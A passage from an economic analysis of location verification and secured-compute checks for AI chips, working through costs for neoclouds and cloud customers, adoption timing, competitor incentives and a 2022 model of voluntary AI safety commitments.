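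Features that need special treatment in the factory are harder to justify on cheap chips. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering about a 2020 study of embedding location tracking in chips by programming and testing them in isolated secure rooms. Doing so would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and Infineon decided against it. The same $3 would be about 0.01% of the price of a $25,000 GPU. Securing a GPU would certainly cost more than that, but even $250 would be 1% of the price.

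The cloud customer needs a slightly different condition. If it spends *E* a year on computing, and it is the one who bears the slowdown, verified computing is worth buying when the value of the proof is greater than

*E* × [(1 + *m*) / (1 − *o*) − 1].

A bank that rents 100 chips all year at $2.40 an hour spends about $2.1 million. With a 10% surcharge and a 5% slowdown, the same amount of work costs 15.8% more, or about $330,000. That may be worth paying if the alternative is to buy and secure its own servers, or to leave its customers' records out of the project. A location check with a 3% surcharge and no slowdown would add about $63,000, which the bank might accept if a regulator wanted proof that the data stayed in the country. A start-up training a model on public data would have no reason to pay either amount.

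### Adopting now or waiting a year

A neocloud that expects the checks to pay eventually might still do better to wait. By waiting a year, it keeps the set-up money for longer, may pay less for the same system and avoids choosing one that regulators later reject. Let *K* be the set-up cost, *r* the yearly interest rate, *d* the yearly fall in the set-up cost, *q* the chance that the neocloud has to redo the work and *U* the cost of doing so. Adopting now is better if the first year's gains from premiums and access, minus the margin on lost customers, are greater than roughly

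*F* + *K* × (*r* + *d*) + *q* × *U*.

For the neocloud with 10,000 chips, suppose that set-up costs $2 million, interest is 10% and the set-up cost falls by 20% a year. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of having to spend another $1 million to meet a different standard. The first year then has to bring in

$1 million + $2 million × 30% + 30% × $1 million = $1.9 million.

About 570 additional chips, or a 1.1% premium on every sale, would be enough. The neocloud should therefore start now if its next large order depends on the checks, and probably wait if it hopes only for a better reputation.

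An early adopter risks having to redo the work. CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any suitable method during a testing period and then either mandate the best one or keep the choice open. A neocloud that installs Nvidia's software today relies on servers that Nvidia runs. If BIS later put a certified third party in charge, the neocloud might have to connect its chips to a second system.

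For a check that needs only software, retrofitting is cheap. If installation stopped all 10,000 chips for two hours, the lost rent would be

10,000 × 2 hours × $2.40 = $48,000.

IAPS thinks that the security modules on existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support location checks after a firmware update, but a tamper-proof enclosure has to be installed before the chip leaves the factory. A neocloud that buys a large batch of chips just before a factory-installed feature like this appears may be unable to offer it until it replaces those chips several years later. Timing therefore matters mainly when the neocloud is about to place an order.

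Costs are also likely to fall. Researchers are looking for ways to achieve the same accuracy with fewer landmarks, and adding a data centre to an existing network is cheap. The neocloud could pay nothing, as is already the case with Fleet Intelligence, if the designer decides to cover the cost.

A small neocloud can hardly influence the standard itself, but starting early lets it find problems during a trial, before the law requires a report on every unexplained result. For example, its replies may be slow because traffic within Malaysia detours through another country. If the trial reveals this, the landmark operator can correct how it converts delays into distances for that region, and the neocloud has a record of honest behaviour before anyone suspects it.

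A neocloud that waits may also never have to pay at all. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location verification made sense only while the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer. The rule and the defence bill of late 2026 make an early reversal less likely, but a neocloud should still be wary of any investment that needs five years of export controls to pay for itself. A location check that costs $2 million to set up and brings in 1,500 additional chips pays for itself in about six months.

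### How competitors respond

The gains also depend on what other providers do, and the two incentives work in opposite ways. If one of two similar neoclouds in Johor installs location checks and a fifth of its customers pay 5% more, it earns $1.7 million in premiums, or $0.7 million after costs. If the other copies it, customers can get verified chips from either, so the premium disappears and both lose $1 million a year. The second neocloud therefore has no reason to follow, and only one company adopts verification.

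Suppose instead that Nvidia has 1,500 chips, worth $5 million a year in profit, for the two neoclouds and serves verified buyers first. If both verify or neither does, they share the chips equally. The table shows the first neocloud's yearly profit from the chips after the cost of the checks.

| | Competitor verifies | Competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| First neocloud verifies | $1.5 million | $4.0 million |
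| First neocloud does not | 0 | $2.5 million |

Each neocloud earns more by verifying, whatever its competitor does, so both will install the checks. Each will then be $1 million a year worse off than if neither had, because they get the same chips as before. This prisoner's dilemma helps export enforcement, which needs nearly all honest owners to take part.

If verification increased the total supply, for example because BIS approved exports it would otherwise refuse, both neoclouds could gain. Each might receive 1,500 chips and make $4 million. Neoclouds therefore have good reason to support a scheme that leads to more licences and to resent one that only changes who gets chips first, even though they would join either.

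Both examples assume that a company that installs the checks behaves honestly. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models what happens when companies can break their promises. In the model, developers race to be first with a powerful AI technology. Taking safety precautions costs money and slows a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster that destroys its gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

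Han and colleagues find that punishing every risk-taker can leave society worse off, because some risks are small enough to be worth taking for faster progress. They then let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and have either other developers or an institution punish only those who sign and break it. With this arrangement, the model produces socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they considered.

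The result supports voluntary schemes with penalties, but two of the model's assumptions fit chip verification poorly. The first is that someone will notice when a developer breaks its promise, which is difficult with chips. Location checks could supply part of that evidence, so they are more useful for enforcing a promise than as the promise itself. The second is that reckless developers are harmed by the disasters they cause. A neocloud that sells its chips to a Chinese buyer isn't harmed in this way, because the damage falls on the United States, so the penalty alone has to deter the sale.

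Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on how much the company would lose. At the earlier estimate, a neocloud could earn about $19 million by diverting 1,000 chips. If it wanted 3,000 new chips a year, and Nvidia found out and stopped supplying it, it would lose $30 million in profit over the next two years. That loss would outweigh the gain if the neocloud expected to be caught. With only an even chance of being caught, its expected loss would be $15 million, and cheating would pay unless it also feared prosecution or considered profits beyond those two years.
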